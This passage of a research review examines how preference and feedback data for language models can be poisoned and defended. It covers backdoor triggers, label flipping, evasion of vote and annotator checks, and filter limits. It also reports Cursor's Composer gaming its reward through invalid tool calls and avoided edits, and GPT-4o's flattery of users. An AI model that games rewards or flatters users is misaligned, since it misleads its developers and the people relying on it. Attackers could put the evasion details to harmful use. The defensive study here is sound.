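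It also makes detection harder, because honest users leave very short histories too. At the rate Meta reported, someone who has received 2,000 messages from its chatbot will on average have given two hearts, which is too few to calculate a meaningful average or to compare that person's tastes with other people's. An account with only two ratings therefore doesn't stand out on a chatbot as it would on a film site.

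The developer does have other records, such as the text of the conversations, when each account was created and how quickly it sends messages. A detector can use them only if the developer's rules allow it. Anthropic separates feedback from user IDs, so anyone who later examines the training data presumably can't group the ratings by account. Public collections of votes may have the same problem if they omit or replace the voters' identities.

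Paid annotators are the exception because each makes many judgements, often under a contractor's supervision. A developer can therefore compare an annotator's choices with those of colleagues, much as a shilling detector compares users.

### Cursor's five-hour training cycle

Most of the reasons why language models are harder to attack than recommenders depend on training being slow and feedback being only a small part of it. Neither seems to be true for one part of the training at Cursor, which makes a code editor. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on its users' behaviour, a method they call real-time reinforcement learning.

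Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version of the model. Cursor turns these interactions into rewards, calculates how to adjust all of the model's weights, and tests the new version to check that it hasn't become significantly worse. If the results are good, Cursor releases it to users. The process takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions in a day.

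Users can give feedback through their behavior, without pressing a rating button. The measures that Jackson and colleagues report include whether an edit stays in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied reply. In a comparison on live traffic, the improved model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies were 3.13% less common.

The article does not discuss hostile users. The right-hand column of the table is therefore inference from what Cursor describes.

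| Point of comparison | What Cursor states | What this could mean for a poisoner |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the effect | A new version can appear every five hours, and users usually react within an hour of a suggested edit | The attacker could compare versions on the same day and adjust the attack |
| Who writes the content | The current model writes nearly all the responses it learns from | The attacker can choose the task and the reaction but can't insert a response |
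| Whether the contribution counts | Each cycle turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards | Ordinary use may influence training, unless Cursor filters it out |
| Tests before release | Every new version must pass a set of tests | Broad damage would probably fail them, but a narrow bad habit might not |
| Competing signals | The reward is noisy, and training needs large batches to make progress | A few accounts would normally have little influence |

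Speed is of limited help to the attacker because small effects are hard to detect from outside. Suppose the attacker wants Composer to choose a particular software library, which it currently chooses in 50% of cases. If the attack raises this to 70%, about 50 test prompts on each version would usually be enough to notice the change. If it raises it to 52%, the attacker would need about 5,000 on each version. The library's share could also change for other reasons, since millions of honest interactions may influence the same update.

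The amount of honest data also matters. Cursor doesn't publish these figures, but if, for illustration, a cycle used two billion tokens and an average conversation had 20,000, the cycle would contain 100,000 conversations. An attacker would need 1,000 conversations in a few hours to supply 1% of them. But if only ten of those conversations involved an obscure library, a handful of false ones might outnumber the honest reactions to it.

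The attacker might also have to repeat the attack in each training cycle. Cursor tries to train each version only on data from that same version, so conversations with an earlier version would be of little use. If honest users dislike the new habit, their reactions should push the model back, but if they don't notice or don't care, the habit could remain without further effort from the attacker. Cursor's published results don't show how long a learned habit lasts.

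Composer has already learned unwanted behavior without any attacker. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues fixed the first problem by counting invalid calls as failures, and the second by changing the reward.

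They discovered the second habit when monitoring showed that Composer was making far fewer edits. A poisoner who affected only one library or one kind of security setting would hardly change an overall figure like that. In the open-ended *LLM Hypnosis* tests, prompting and rating alone usually succeeded, but insecure code was the exception. Those tests also used a small model, a different training method and a much larger poison share, so they don't show that the attack would work on Composer.

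Cursor is also exploring versions of the model for particular organisations. A company with 200 programmers would produce far fewer conversations than Cursor's whole user base, so one dishonest employee could contribute a much larger share of them. But the employee would be easier to identify, because the employer knows who has an account.

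## Tests of whether poisoned feedback can be detected

Cursor noticed one of its model's unwanted behaviors because an overall metric changed. A developer who suspects deliberate poisoning can look more specifically at the examples, the people who submitted them, and the trained model.

### Filtering the examples

The most obvious filter, which removes pairs with harmful content, would also remove honest safety data. Rando and Tramèr point out that developers collect harmful prompts and responses so that training can penalise them. In Rando and Tramèr's attack, a poisoned pair differs from an honest one only in its label and in the secret word at the end of the prompt.

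Baumgärtner and colleagues argue that their poisoned pairs, which promote or criticise a company or group, would also be hard to filter out with anomaly detection or clustering. They compared each of the attacker's responses with the good response it was based on, and found the two very similar in meaning and wording. They inferred the difficulty of filtering from these similarity scores and didn't run a filter.

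Their other measurements suggest that the poison would be easier to find in bulk. They calculated the KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of text differ in how often they use each word. On Anthropic's data it was 0.15 between the preferred and rejected responses, but 0.27 between the preferred and poisoned ones. On the Reddit data the figures were 0.11 and 0.32. Each of the 3,500 poisoned Reddit pairs also names the attacker's target in at least one response, so a developer who counted names would probably notice that many unrelated discussions mentioned Planned Parenthood.

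The poisoned pairs also reused existing prompts. Each prompt normally appears once in the Anthropic data, so a search for repeated prompts should find most of the 2,000 poisoned pairs. An attacker could avoid this by writing new prompts, but that would take more work.

Wang and colleagues tested a filter against their own attack, which aims to make a chatbot's answers longer. The filter removes the 5% of answer pairs with the highest training loss, meaning those with labels to which the reward model assigns the lowest probability. If the model gives answer A a 90% chance of being preferred over answer B, a label for A has a loss of 0.11 and a label for B has a loss of 2.30.

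| | Honest data | Poisoned | Poisoned, then filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 63 | 86 | 77 |
| Answers longer than the honestly trained model's | – | 73% | 65% |
| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 9.9% | 12.0% |

The filter deleted as many pairs as the attacker had flipped, but removed only about 40% of the extra length. The attack was hard to filter because it selected pairs whose two responses get almost equal scores from a reward model trained on honest labels. If that model gives the preferred response a 55% chance of being preferred, flipping the label raises the loss only from 0.60 to 0.80. Many of the pairs with the highest loss are therefore probably ones the attacker did not flip.

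The rise in harmful answers suggests that some of the deleted pairs were useful for safety training, and Wang and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the filter damages safety. But the reward model trained on the filtered data was slightly better at distinguishing safe responses from harmful ones (69.9% against 69.0%), so random variation in the later training may explain part of the rise.

A secret trigger word should be much easier to find than a preference for length. Wang and colleagues and Baumgärtner and colleagues both say that unusual triggers would reveal an attack, and a rough calculation supports them. A reward model trained on unpoisoned data disagrees with about 27% of the labels in Anthropic's harmlessness data. If an attacker flips the labels on 212 pairs that contain the secret word, the model should disagree with about 155 of those labels, compared with about 57 if they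 had not been flipped. Such a large gap would almost never occur by chance, even if the developer checked every word in the dataset.

This check requires a reward model trained on data the developer trusts. It would also miss poisoned examples with correct labels, such as the altered pictures described earlier, and it works poorly for triggers that have no fixed wording.

### Using a language model to vet ratings

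Developers could use a strong language model to rate the same responses that users rated, and discard the user ratings that differ from the model's. This would work only if the model's rating were usually right when it differed from an honest user's.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give reasons to doubt this. They had a model plant small errors in answers to 500 difficult questions, for example by reversing a condition in a program. Another model then revised each answer twice, once with feedback about the error and once without. They repeated the experiment on real conversations in which users had complained about an answer.

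The table's last column covers only cases where the revision with feedback fixed the problem and the other revision did not. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, should have preferred the fixed answer every time.

| Errors and revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 43% | 78% | 81% |
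| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The judge did worst on the stronger model's answers. It could also declare a tie, so 34% doesn't mean it chose the faulty answer in the other 66% of cases.

The results on real complaints are less certain than those on planted errors. A model decided which revisions had fixed the problem, and the researchers compared some of its decisions with a person's. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.81 for the planted errors but only 0.24 for the real complaints.

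A model also seems to be worse at judging errors it can't fix without feedback. As a judge, Gemini 3 Flash preferred the right answer 88% of the time for errors it could fix by itself, and 72% of the time for errors it could fix only with feedback. A developer who trusted the judge over the users would tend to discard the feedback that could teach the model most.

The study concerns honest feedback, so it doesn't show how many malicious ratings a judge would catch. A judge might do well at a narrower task, such as checking whether a user gave a thumbs-up to a false statement about a well-known subject. It would have much less evidence of poisoning if the attacker promoted one acceptable brand over another.

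Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used a language model to decide whether a complaint would apply to everyone who asked the same question. A request for a vegan version of a recipe, for example, would not. The model kept 48% of the complaints, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its decisions. Models can therefore sort feedback fairly well, but more than half of these complaints reflected one person's needs. A filter based on the assumption that all honest users want the same answer would discard much honest feedback.

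### What a good filter leaves behind

Suppose a developer has 100,000 preference pairs, 1,000 of them poisoned, and a filter that catches 90% of the poisoned pairs and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

| | Poisoned | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Removed | 900 | 4,950 |
| Left | 100 | 94,050 |

Only 15% of the removed pairs are poisoned, because honest pairs far outnumbered poisoned ones before filtering. If people checked every removed pair to recover the honest ones, the work would take about 290 hours at three minutes per pair. If only 100 pairs had been poisoned, the same filter would remove 90 of them along with 4,995 honest pairs, and fewer than 2% of the removed pairs would be poisoned.

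The poison share falls from 1% to about 0.1%. Whether the remaining 100 pairs matter depends on what the attacker wants.

Poisoning 0.1% of the pairs would probably be too little for a general backdoor. Rando and Tramèr needed 212 poisoned pairs to bring their reward model's accuracy close to chance when the secret word was present, and about 2,100 to change the chatbot. When Pathmanathan and colleagues flipped 0.1% of the labels (about 42 pairs), choosing them carefully did no more damage than choosing them at random. The line that Fu and colleagues fitted for Llama 3 and Tesla also predicts almost no effect at 0.1%.

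A hundred pairs could still do damage on a narrow subject. In the voting example, where ten honest comparisons split seven to three, five false votes would reverse the majority. If a reward model simply counted votes, a hundred false ones could do this for 20 small companies. Wan and colleagues needed only 100 examples to make a model misjudge texts about James Bond, although those examples made up 2% of a small training set of a different kind.

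The surviving tenth of the poisoned pairs will also be the ones that look most like honest data, so they are unlikely to be a random sample. If the attacker submitted 10,000 pairs instead of 1,000, about 1,000 would survive the same filter. But the attack would take ten times as much work, and the filter would flag about 9,000 poisoned pairs instead of 900, which might prompt an investigation.

### Testing voters

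A false vote may look ordinary by itself but suspicious alongside the same person's other votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* proposes a test for Chatbot Arena that compares an account's votes with those of honest users.

For each vote, the site looks up the probability that an honest user would have made the same choice. It multiplies these probabilities to get the likelihood *L* of the whole sequence, and calculates

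T = −2 ln L

A high *T* means that an honest user would be unlikely to vote this way. The site simulates many honest users and flags the account if fewer than 1% of them have a *T* at least as large as the account's.

Suppose an account votes only on pairs in which 70% of honest users prefer the first model. Ten votes in a row for the second model would have a likelihood of 0.3^10, or about 0.000006, and the site would flag the account. A random voter would be harder to catch, because the test would flag only about one in 20 such voters after ten votes and would need roughly 35 votes to have an even chance of flagging one.

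Attackers could therefore limit the risk by casting few votes from each account. Spreading the 45,000 interactions in the earlier example over 4,500 accounts instead of 450 would raise the cost of phone confirmations to between $450 and $2,250.

The test also flags 1% of honest accounts by design. On a site with 100,000 honest voters and 450 attackers, it would flag about 1,000 honest people and at most 450 attackers. In practice it would probably flag more honest people, because it assumes they all have the same preferences. Someone who only asks about programming may rank the models very differently from the average visitor.

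In simulations, the test could identify attackers who always voted for their target and chose at random when it was absent. It failed when attackers used the public ranking to decide their votes in battles without the target. The ranking's scores show how often honest users prefer one model to another, so an attacker can vote in the same proportions. Since the target appears in only about one battle in 65, an account with 100 votes would contain one or two dishonest ones.

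Min and colleagues measured how much of the gain in rank an attacker would lose by evading the test. Their best-informed attacker, who had the full voting history and manipulated votes on every pair, was easy to detect. When this attacker cast about 20% of the votes normally, the detection rate fell to 20%, and the target model kept more than 85% of its gain in rank. The attacker who used only the public scores was hard to detect even without this precaution.

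### Publishing a slightly wrong ranking

The site can make copying the ranking less useful by adding random noise to the scores before it publishes them. An attacker who copies the altered ranking will vote differently from honest users. The site knows both versions, so for each account it can calculate

probability of the votes under the altered ranking / probability under the true ranking

A high ratio suggests that the voter is copying. For example, if honest users prefer one of two models 70% of the time but the altered scores imply a tie, the copier will split votes on that pair evenly. This attacker would be about as easy to detect as the random voter.

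In the researchers' simulations, more noise made attackers easier to catch but moved models further from their true places in the ranking. People visit the site to learn which models are better, so its operators can't add much noise without making the ranking less useful.

The simulated attacker trusted the published ranking. A more careful attacker could estimate the true scores from the site's released votes. To prevent this, the site would have to stop releasing data or alter it too, which would make the data less useful for training reward models.

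The researchers acknowledge that no such test could stop an attacker rich enough to hire many people to vote, so they judge defences by how many malicious votes an account can cast before the site detects the account.

Someone attacking a reward model has no public ranking to copy, but an annotator can disguise an attack just as simply by labeling most pairs honestly and lying only about one subject. If a developer has removed the user IDs from its chatbot ratings, it may be unable to run this kind of test on individual users.

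### Removing unlikely votes

Min and colleagues also tested defences that don't depend on a long voting history. One suspends a voter who makes the same choice in 100 battles in a row, and discards that voter's next 200 votes. This removed 80% of the gain made by an attacker who abstained whenever the target was absent. An attacker can evade this defence by choosing at random instead of abstaining.

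Another defence filters individual votes rather than accounts. If past votes imply that A beats B more often than some threshold, the site discards new votes for B. The table gives the average number of places the target gained.

| Attacker | Discard upsets only above 90% | Discard upsets above 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Votes only on the target | 5 | 3 |
| Votes on any pair, full history | 10 | 6 |
| Votes on any pair, public scores only | 9 | 7 |

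Even the stricter version left the better attacks with most of their effect, and it also removes honest votes. If 80% of people prefer A, the site would discard the other 20% of new votes on that pair, and A would appear to win every time. A similar rule applied to preference data would make people appear to agree when they don't.

### Checking annotators against each other

Paid annotators leave longer records than voters, and a developer can give the same pair to several of them. Suppose honest annotators each independently choose the better response 80% of the time. Two of them will agree on 68% of pairs. An annotator who reverses every label will agree with an honest colleague on only 32%. About ten shared pairs should be enough to raise suspicion.

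An annotator who reverses only 5% of labels would agree with colleagues 66% of the time, and telling 66% from 68% would take about 3,600 shared pairs. But if all the reversed labels concern one subject, agreement on that subject would be only 32%, so a developer who checked each subject separately could find the problem with far fewer pairs. It would be hard to know how to divide the data into subjects, since an attacker's target might be as narrow as a single company.

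The developer can also use agreement to decide which labels to keep. With one attacker and two honest annotators on a pair, a majority vote gives the wrong answer 36% of the time, compared with about 10% for three honest annotators. If the developer keeps only unanimous labels, the attacker's false label survives only when both honest annotators are also wrong, which happens 4% of the time. But this rule triples the labelling work and discards almost half of the honestly labelled pairs. It would also remove many of the close comparisons, which may be the most informative.

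Rando and Tramèr mention a cheaper safeguard, which is to have different people write the prompts and rank the responses. In the dataset they poisoned, the same person did both. If the jobs were separated, an attacker's prompt would usually go to an honest annotator, who would prefer the safer response.

If the developer assigned prompts to rankers at random, an attacker who did 5% of the prompt writing and 5% of the ranking would rank only 5% of their own prompts, so 0.25% of the dataset would contain both the trigger and a false label. Attackers would have to do about 22% of all the work to reach the 5% that Rando and Tramèr needed. The dataset's creators hadn't tried random assignment because they got good results with a single annotator. Random assignment would not stop label flips that need no trigger.

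### Testing the finished model

Ordinary accuracy tests are poor at revealing a backdoor. Rando and Tramèr's smaller reward model scored the safer response higher in 74% of ordinary test pairs when 10% of its training data was poisoned, and in 73% when the data was honest. The larger model's figure fell only from 77% to 75% with poisoning. The chatbots' answers to prompts without the secret word also stayed about as safe as before.

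The attack in Baumgärtner and colleagues' experiments used no secret word, yet it didn't change the reward models' accuracy on ordinary pairs. With or without poison, accuracy was 71.8% on the Anthropic data and about 73% on the Reddit data. But the finished chatbots often mentioned the target in almost every answer. Testing only the reward model can therefore miss an attack that a developer would notice by reading a few dozen of the chatbot's answers.

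Some backdoors also affect prompts without the trigger. Wang and colleagues tried a version of their attack meant to lengthen answers only to questions beginning with "How". On other prompts, the average answer grew from 62 to 71 tokens, and the rate of harmful answers rose from 8.5% to 14.3%. A developer who tested about 600 prompts on each of two versions of the model would have a good chance of detecting the rise in harmful answers, but would still have to work out whether poison or some other change had caused it.

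Attackers can limit such side effects, but doing so weakens the attack. Wang and colleagues' main attack includes a step meant to preserve the model's safety. When they left it out, the average answer grew to 116 tokens instead of 86, but harmful answers also rose to 16.7%, more than twice the rate of the honestly trained model. An ordinary safety test would probably catch that increase.

A developer who wants to check particular names can use a more sensitive test. Baumgärtner and colleagues replaced the attacker's target in the poisoned responses with a similar name, such as Pepsi for Coca-Cola. On the Anthropic data, the poisoned reward models scored the poisoned response above the good one in 88% of pairs with the original name, but in 64% with the substitute. On the Reddit data, the rate fell from 90% to 75%.

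The researchers made the swap to check that the models had learned the name and not just the style of the poisoned responses. Developers could make the same comparison with neutral text and investigate any reward model that scored one brand much higher than its rivals. They would need a list of names to try, which might not include a small company.

### Searching for a trigger

A developer can search for an unknown trigger by adding candidate words to test prompts and checking whether the reward model reverses its judgements. In Rando and Tramèr's attack with 5% of the training data poisoned, the smaller reward model scored the safer response higher in about 74% of pairs without the trigger and 28% with it. In a test of 50 pairs, that would be about 37 pairs without the trigger and 14 with it, so a quick first test could rule out most words.

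If the trigger is a single word or symbol, the developer could try every item in the model's vocabulary. With 100,000 items and 50 pairs each, this would require scoring 10 million responses. Trying every combination of two items would require scoring a trillion, so longer triggers need a search method that doesn't test every combination.

A developer who still has the training data can search for a planted trigger much more easily. The trigger must appear in the poisoned prompts, so the developer needs to test only words and phrases that recur in the data. This search would cover the short question that Fu and colleagues used as a trigger, even though it looks ordinary, but not the trigger that Wu and colleagues used, which was any mention of AI rather than a fixed phrase.

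The reward model is also easier to test than the chatbot because it scores any response the developer supplies, while the chatbot has to write a harmful answer before anyone can see it. DPO has no separate reward model, but the developer can run a similar test by comparing the probabilities the chatbot gives to two prepared responses.

Even a thorough search can only find behaviour the model currently has. In experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, clean training suppressed a backdoor almost completely, but a small amount of further poison brought it back. Rando and Tramèr released their poisoned models so that others could study such problems, and called for future research on scalable ways to detect hostile feedback.

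### Tracing a bad habit back to the data

Once a developer has noticed an unwanted behavior, they may be able to trace it to the training data. Meta's researchers saw both their chatbot's farewells and the hearts that users give at the end of a conversation, and suspected that the hearts had caused the farewells. Such a link is harder to find when it involves a few hundred records among a million.

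Developers can search more systematically by using gradients. Each training pair pushes the model's weights in some direction, and the developer can calculate which direction would strengthen the bad habit. Pairs that push the weights that way are suspect. In the log-linear model from the mathematical section, these are the pairs whose arrows point towards the attacker's target.

Attack experiments suggest that this would be less precise for a real language model. When Pathmanathan and colleagues chose which labels to flip, a simple score worked better than gradients. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, picking the pairs most similar to the target often worked as well as using gradients. Similarity should therefore also help a developer find the pairs that matter, so searching for training pairs that resemble the bad answer is a sensible first step.

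Neither method shows that a pair is malicious, because honest users who like long answers push a model in the same direction as an attacker who wants them. Someone would still need to check the suspect pairs, preferably along with the accounts that submitted them. Tracing also begins only after someone has noticed the model's habit, and by then the model may have been in use for months.

### Keeping the training data separate

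Other defences try to reduce the harm from poisoned data without detecting it. For example, Baumgärtner and colleagues recommend using different sources for the fine-tuning data and the reward model data.

They only simulated this defence, by having an unpoisoned reward model choose among a poisoned chatbot's responses, and didn't train a chatbot on those choices. Sanderson and colleagues' experiments with PPO provide more direct support, because the attack failed when only the fine-tuning data or only the reward model's data was poisoned.

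Separation protects much less under DPO. In the same study, poisoning 2% of the preference pairs was enough for an attack to succeed completely, with no poison in the fine-tuning data. Using different datasets also doesn't help if the same attacker has contributed to both.

Baumgärtner and colleagues also tried a smaller reward model, which might be less able to learn from a few unusual pairs. On the Anthropic data, it scored the attacker's response higher than the good one in 74% of pairs, compared with 88% for the larger model. On the Reddit data, the figure was 90% for both models.

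### Corrections for random errors

Several variants of DPO are meant to cope with wrong labels. One of them, rDPO, corrects for labels that annotators have reversed at random at a known rate. Suppose 700 of 1,000 people prefer A, and random errors reverse 10% of the votes. The recorded share for A falls to 66%. The correction subtracts the error rate and rescales the rest:

(0.66 − 0.10) / (1 − 2 × 0.10) = 0.70

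This restores the true share. Now suppose an attacker reverses 400 of the votes for A, leaving it with 30%. If the developer still assumes that 10% of labels are wrong, the correction gives

(0.30 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.25

and moves the result further in the attacker's favour. The method treats the recorded majority as correct, and on this subject the attacker has become the majority.

In the label-flip tests by Fu and colleagues, rDPO was hardly better than ordinary DPO and IPO was only somewhat better, which is consistent with this reasoning. Good performance under random flips is therefore weak evidence of good performance under flips that an attacker has chosen.

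### TPO and limits on confidence

In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) propose a variant that prepares the model for differences between its training data and the conditions in which people will use it. The first part gives more weight to the user groups on which the model does worst, to guard against a change in the mix of groups. The second makes small changes to each prompt's numerical representation, in the direction that worsens the model's performance most. The third assumes that each label could be wrong with probability up to ρ.

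The third part bears most directly on label flips. Under its definition, the training error for a pair becomes

−log p + ρ × max(m, 0)

where *p* is the probability the model gives to the recorded choice and *m* is that choice's lead in score. The extra term grows with the lead, so training on one pair stops once *p* reaches 1 − ρ. If ρ is 0.1, no label can push the model beyond 90% confidence.

The method makes it easier for an attacker to erase an honest preference but harder to reverse it. If there are 700 honest votes for A and 300 for B, each treated as a separate example, then with ordinary training 400 false votes for B produce a tie, and any more make B the favourite. With a ρ of 0.1, about 260 false votes are enough for a tie, but the attacker needs about 575 to make B the favourite.

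Giving more weight to the groups on which the model does worst could even help an attacker. If false labels are concentrated in a small group and contradict the rest of the data, the model will do badly on that group, and training will then give that group more weight. Jian and Yang designed TPO for changing conditions and noisy feedback, so success on those problems would not show that it resists a deliberate attack.

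### Trimming under random and chosen flips

Yang and colleagues designed their trimming method for attackers who choose which labels to flip, so its benefit depends on which pairs have false labels. Suppose 1,000 labels in a dataset of 100,000 are false, and the developer removes the 1,000 pairs with the largest potential effect. Trimming removes all the false labels if the attacker flipped exactly those pairs, but if the false labels are spread at random, it removes only about ten of them, along with 990 honest pairs.

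In the researchers' experiments on the Reddit data, Anthropic's data and UltraFeedback, full trimming consistently helped most when the flips were concentrated on high-impact pairs. The softer version, which gives these pairs less weight, kept more of the honest information. A stronger penalty on changes to the model's weights also limited the attacker's effect, but moved the results away from those of ordinary training on honest data.

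Most of this work uses log-linear policies, and the researchers describe their tests on small nonlinear ones as preliminary. It is therefore still unknown whether trimming would protect a full-sized chatbot.

### Attackers who know the defence

A defence that works against an unsuspecting attacker may fail once the attacker learns about it. The tests differ widely in how much the attacker knows about the defence.

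| Defence | Did the attacker know about it? |
|---|---|
| Removing pairs with the highest loss (Wang and colleagues) | No. The attack's selection method happened to make the filter less effective |
| Likelihood test for voters | Yes. Attackers evaded it by copying honest votes |
| Altered public ranking | Partly. The attacker tried to look honest, but trusted the altered scores |
| Suspending voters for repeated choices (Min and colleagues) | Not in the test where it removed 80% of the gain. Random choices get round it |
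| Discarding unlikely votes (Min and colleagues) | No. The attacks were the same with and without the filter |
| Separate data sources (Baumgärtner and colleagues) | No. The researchers reused an existing poisoned chatbot |
| rDPO and IPO (Fu and colleagues) | No. The attack was not tailored to either method |
| Trimming (Yang and colleagues) | The theoretical guarantee covers an attacker who knows the rule, under its assumptions |

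An outsider won't always know which defences a developer uses. Chatbot Arena has published its security policy, but a company that trains on private ratings can keep its filters secret, leaving attackers to guess what will look suspicious. Secrecy could make a simple filter work better than it would against an informed attacker, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking how well the filter works.

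## What has been observed in deployed systems

Nobody seems to have publicly confirmed a case of outsiders poisoning the preference or feedback data of a deployed language model. General searches of research papers and the web turn up laboratory work instead, such as the attack by Hilel and colleagues, but could miss a case that only a news outlet reported.

### Suspicions about public votes

The operators of Chatbot Arena said in a January 2025 note in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that they were not aware of any attempts to manipulate the ranking. They were already looking for malicious voters, so the statement is some evidence that there were none, but in simulations a careful attacker can evade such checks. The operators may also have missed the 100 automated votes that Zhao and colleagues cast three months earlier, or not counted them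 as manipulation because all were ties.

LMArena's later statement, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, covers companies that test several versions of a model on the site before release. LMArena mentions there that it used to add such models to the ranking once they had collected 2,000 votes. At that threshold, 200 false votes would make up 10% of a model's total.

People can now also make money from the ranking without working for an AI company. *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, by Castle, which sells bot detection, describes a bet on the site Polymarket about which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026. It pays out on whichever company's model leads the Arena's text ranking at noon Eastern Time on 31 December. One Reddit user claimed to have won at least $10,000 on such bets by rigging votes with a script. The site replied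 that a script would not get past its defences, and nobody seems to have independently confirmed either account.

Castle reports no proven attack on the Arena but describes a suspicious case at Spotify. In June 2026 a song briefly reached the top of the US chart, and a bet on it paid out. Spotify then removed more than 500,000 streams that it considered artificial and moved the song down to fourth place. No public proof links the streams to the bet. A developer who trains on ratings could have a similar timing problem, because deleting false ratings after a training run doesn't undo their effect on the model's weights.

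False votes are common on other sites. According to Castle, Reddit said in July 2026 that its systems were revoking nearly two million false votes a day. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset is built from Reddit votes, so it may contain false ones that Reddit failed to remove at the time. The people who cast them presumably wanted to promote or bury a comment, not to influence a language model.

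### Careless voters and paid annotators

Careless voting is easier to document than fraud. Surge AI, which sells annotation services, checked 500 votes from the Arena and disagreed with 52% of them, about the rate expected if the voters had chosen at random. But Surge has a commercial interest in showing that unpaid voters are unreliable, and some of the disagreements may reflect different tastes.

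Surge claims that voters reward bold headings, bullet points and emojis even when the answer is wrong, and that Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to win such votes. When asked what time it was, the model gave a list of options instead of answering. If Surge is right, voters' habits influenced Meta's model without any dishonest votes.

The 52% figure also suggests that a reviewer couldn't find malicious votes just by looking for wrong ones, because too many of those would be honest mistakes. It doesn't measure how well labelling contractors screen their paid annotators, which matters more for reward models. An annotator who can submit random labels for months without losing the job could probably also submit false labels on one subject.

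### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of ratings affecting a production model involved no attacker. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model available in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

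OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which appeared within days, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In the second, on 2 May, it said the update had combined several changes, including better use of feedback, changes to the model's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so their ratings probably amplified the shift towards flattery. The memory feature also made the flattery worse in some cases, although the company had no evidence that it did so generally.

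This explanation fits what researchers have found in ordinary preference data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines the training data of widely used reward models for biases towards flattering, wordy and vague answers, and concludes that standard training can magnify small quirks in the data. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on users' ratings gives a model an incentive to manipulate susceptible users.

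OpenAI had several checks in place before the release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by the company's experts | Some thought the model felt slightly off |
| Specific test for flattery | Not part of the release process |

The company gave more weight to users' reactions than to its experts' impressions, so it released the model. It later called this the wrong decision. In the trial, it had judged the model partly by thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal it had just used in training. This weakness also matters for poisoning, because if users reward a fault, a test based on their ratings will count that fault as an improvement.

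The episode shows that thumbs ratings from ordinary users can be used to train a production model and probably help change its behaviour for everyone. We can't tell how much they contributed, because OpenAI did not publish the number of ratings, their weight in training, or the results of the same update without them.

It also gives little idea of how many false ratings an attacker would need, because the ratings came from a very large group of honest people whose preferences leaned the same way. An attacker with a few thousand ratings would usually be working against such a group, or trying to change the model on a subject that hardly anyone else rates.

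The speed of the discovery is also a poor guide to how quickly a developer would notice poisoning. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and the flattery could appear in a conversation on almost any subject. Suppose instead that a poisoned model gives false answers only about one small company, and that one user in 100,000 asks about it in a given week. Then 5,000 people would ask about the company that week, and few of them would know enough to complain.

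OpenAI has since added tests for flattery to its release process. It also promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even if the only evidence is a tester's impression, and to consider an extra trial phase for volunteers. But a test for flattery wouldn't reveal a preference for one brand. Restoring an older version of the model would remove a newly learned preference, but the next training run could bring it back if the false ratings were still in the data.

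### Campaigns to poison crawled text

Some people openly try to poison AI training data, but the best-known campaigns target text and images that companies collect from the web. For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 931,640 posts written in 25 Reddit communities between November 2022 and June 2026. They found 3,312 that proposed, shared or discussed an action against AI, and 151 of those concerned data poisoning.

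That count leaves out most posts about tools that alter images, which are much more popular. One of these tools, Nightshade, had 250,000 downloads within five days of its release. According to research that Zhang and colleagues cite, fewer than 100 images altered with Nightshade can corrupt an image generator's response to a particular prompt. Later studies found that such tools are much less effective when developers adapt their training or process the images first.

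The main campaign for text and code is Poison Fountain. Its developer runs a web service that generates faulty documents, and website owners can have their sites serve these to AI companies' crawlers. The documents read like ordinary technical writing or source code, but many contain invented facts or broken logic. Zhang and colleagues checked 322 of them by hand and found at least one defect in 68%.

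The campaign seems to depend heavily on one person. The developer announced 11 new versions between February and June 2026 and wrote more than half of the posts in the project's Reddit community. About 40% of the discussions there included claims that the poison works, and 16% included doubts.

The researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, to find out whether any of this output reaches training data. In the six monthly collections from January to June 2026, they found 14 documents from Poison Fountain and 550 from two crawler tarpits, which are sites that trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. The tools' developers ran all three sites. The only independent Poison Fountain site that the researchers checked did not appear in the archive.

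Developers filter such archives before training, so the team ran Poison Fountain's output through four published filtering methods. The table shows how much of it passed.

| Filtering method | Poison Fountain | Ordinary unfiltered material |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 (code) | 93.6% | 95.0% |
| C4 (text) | 50.8% | 15.3% |
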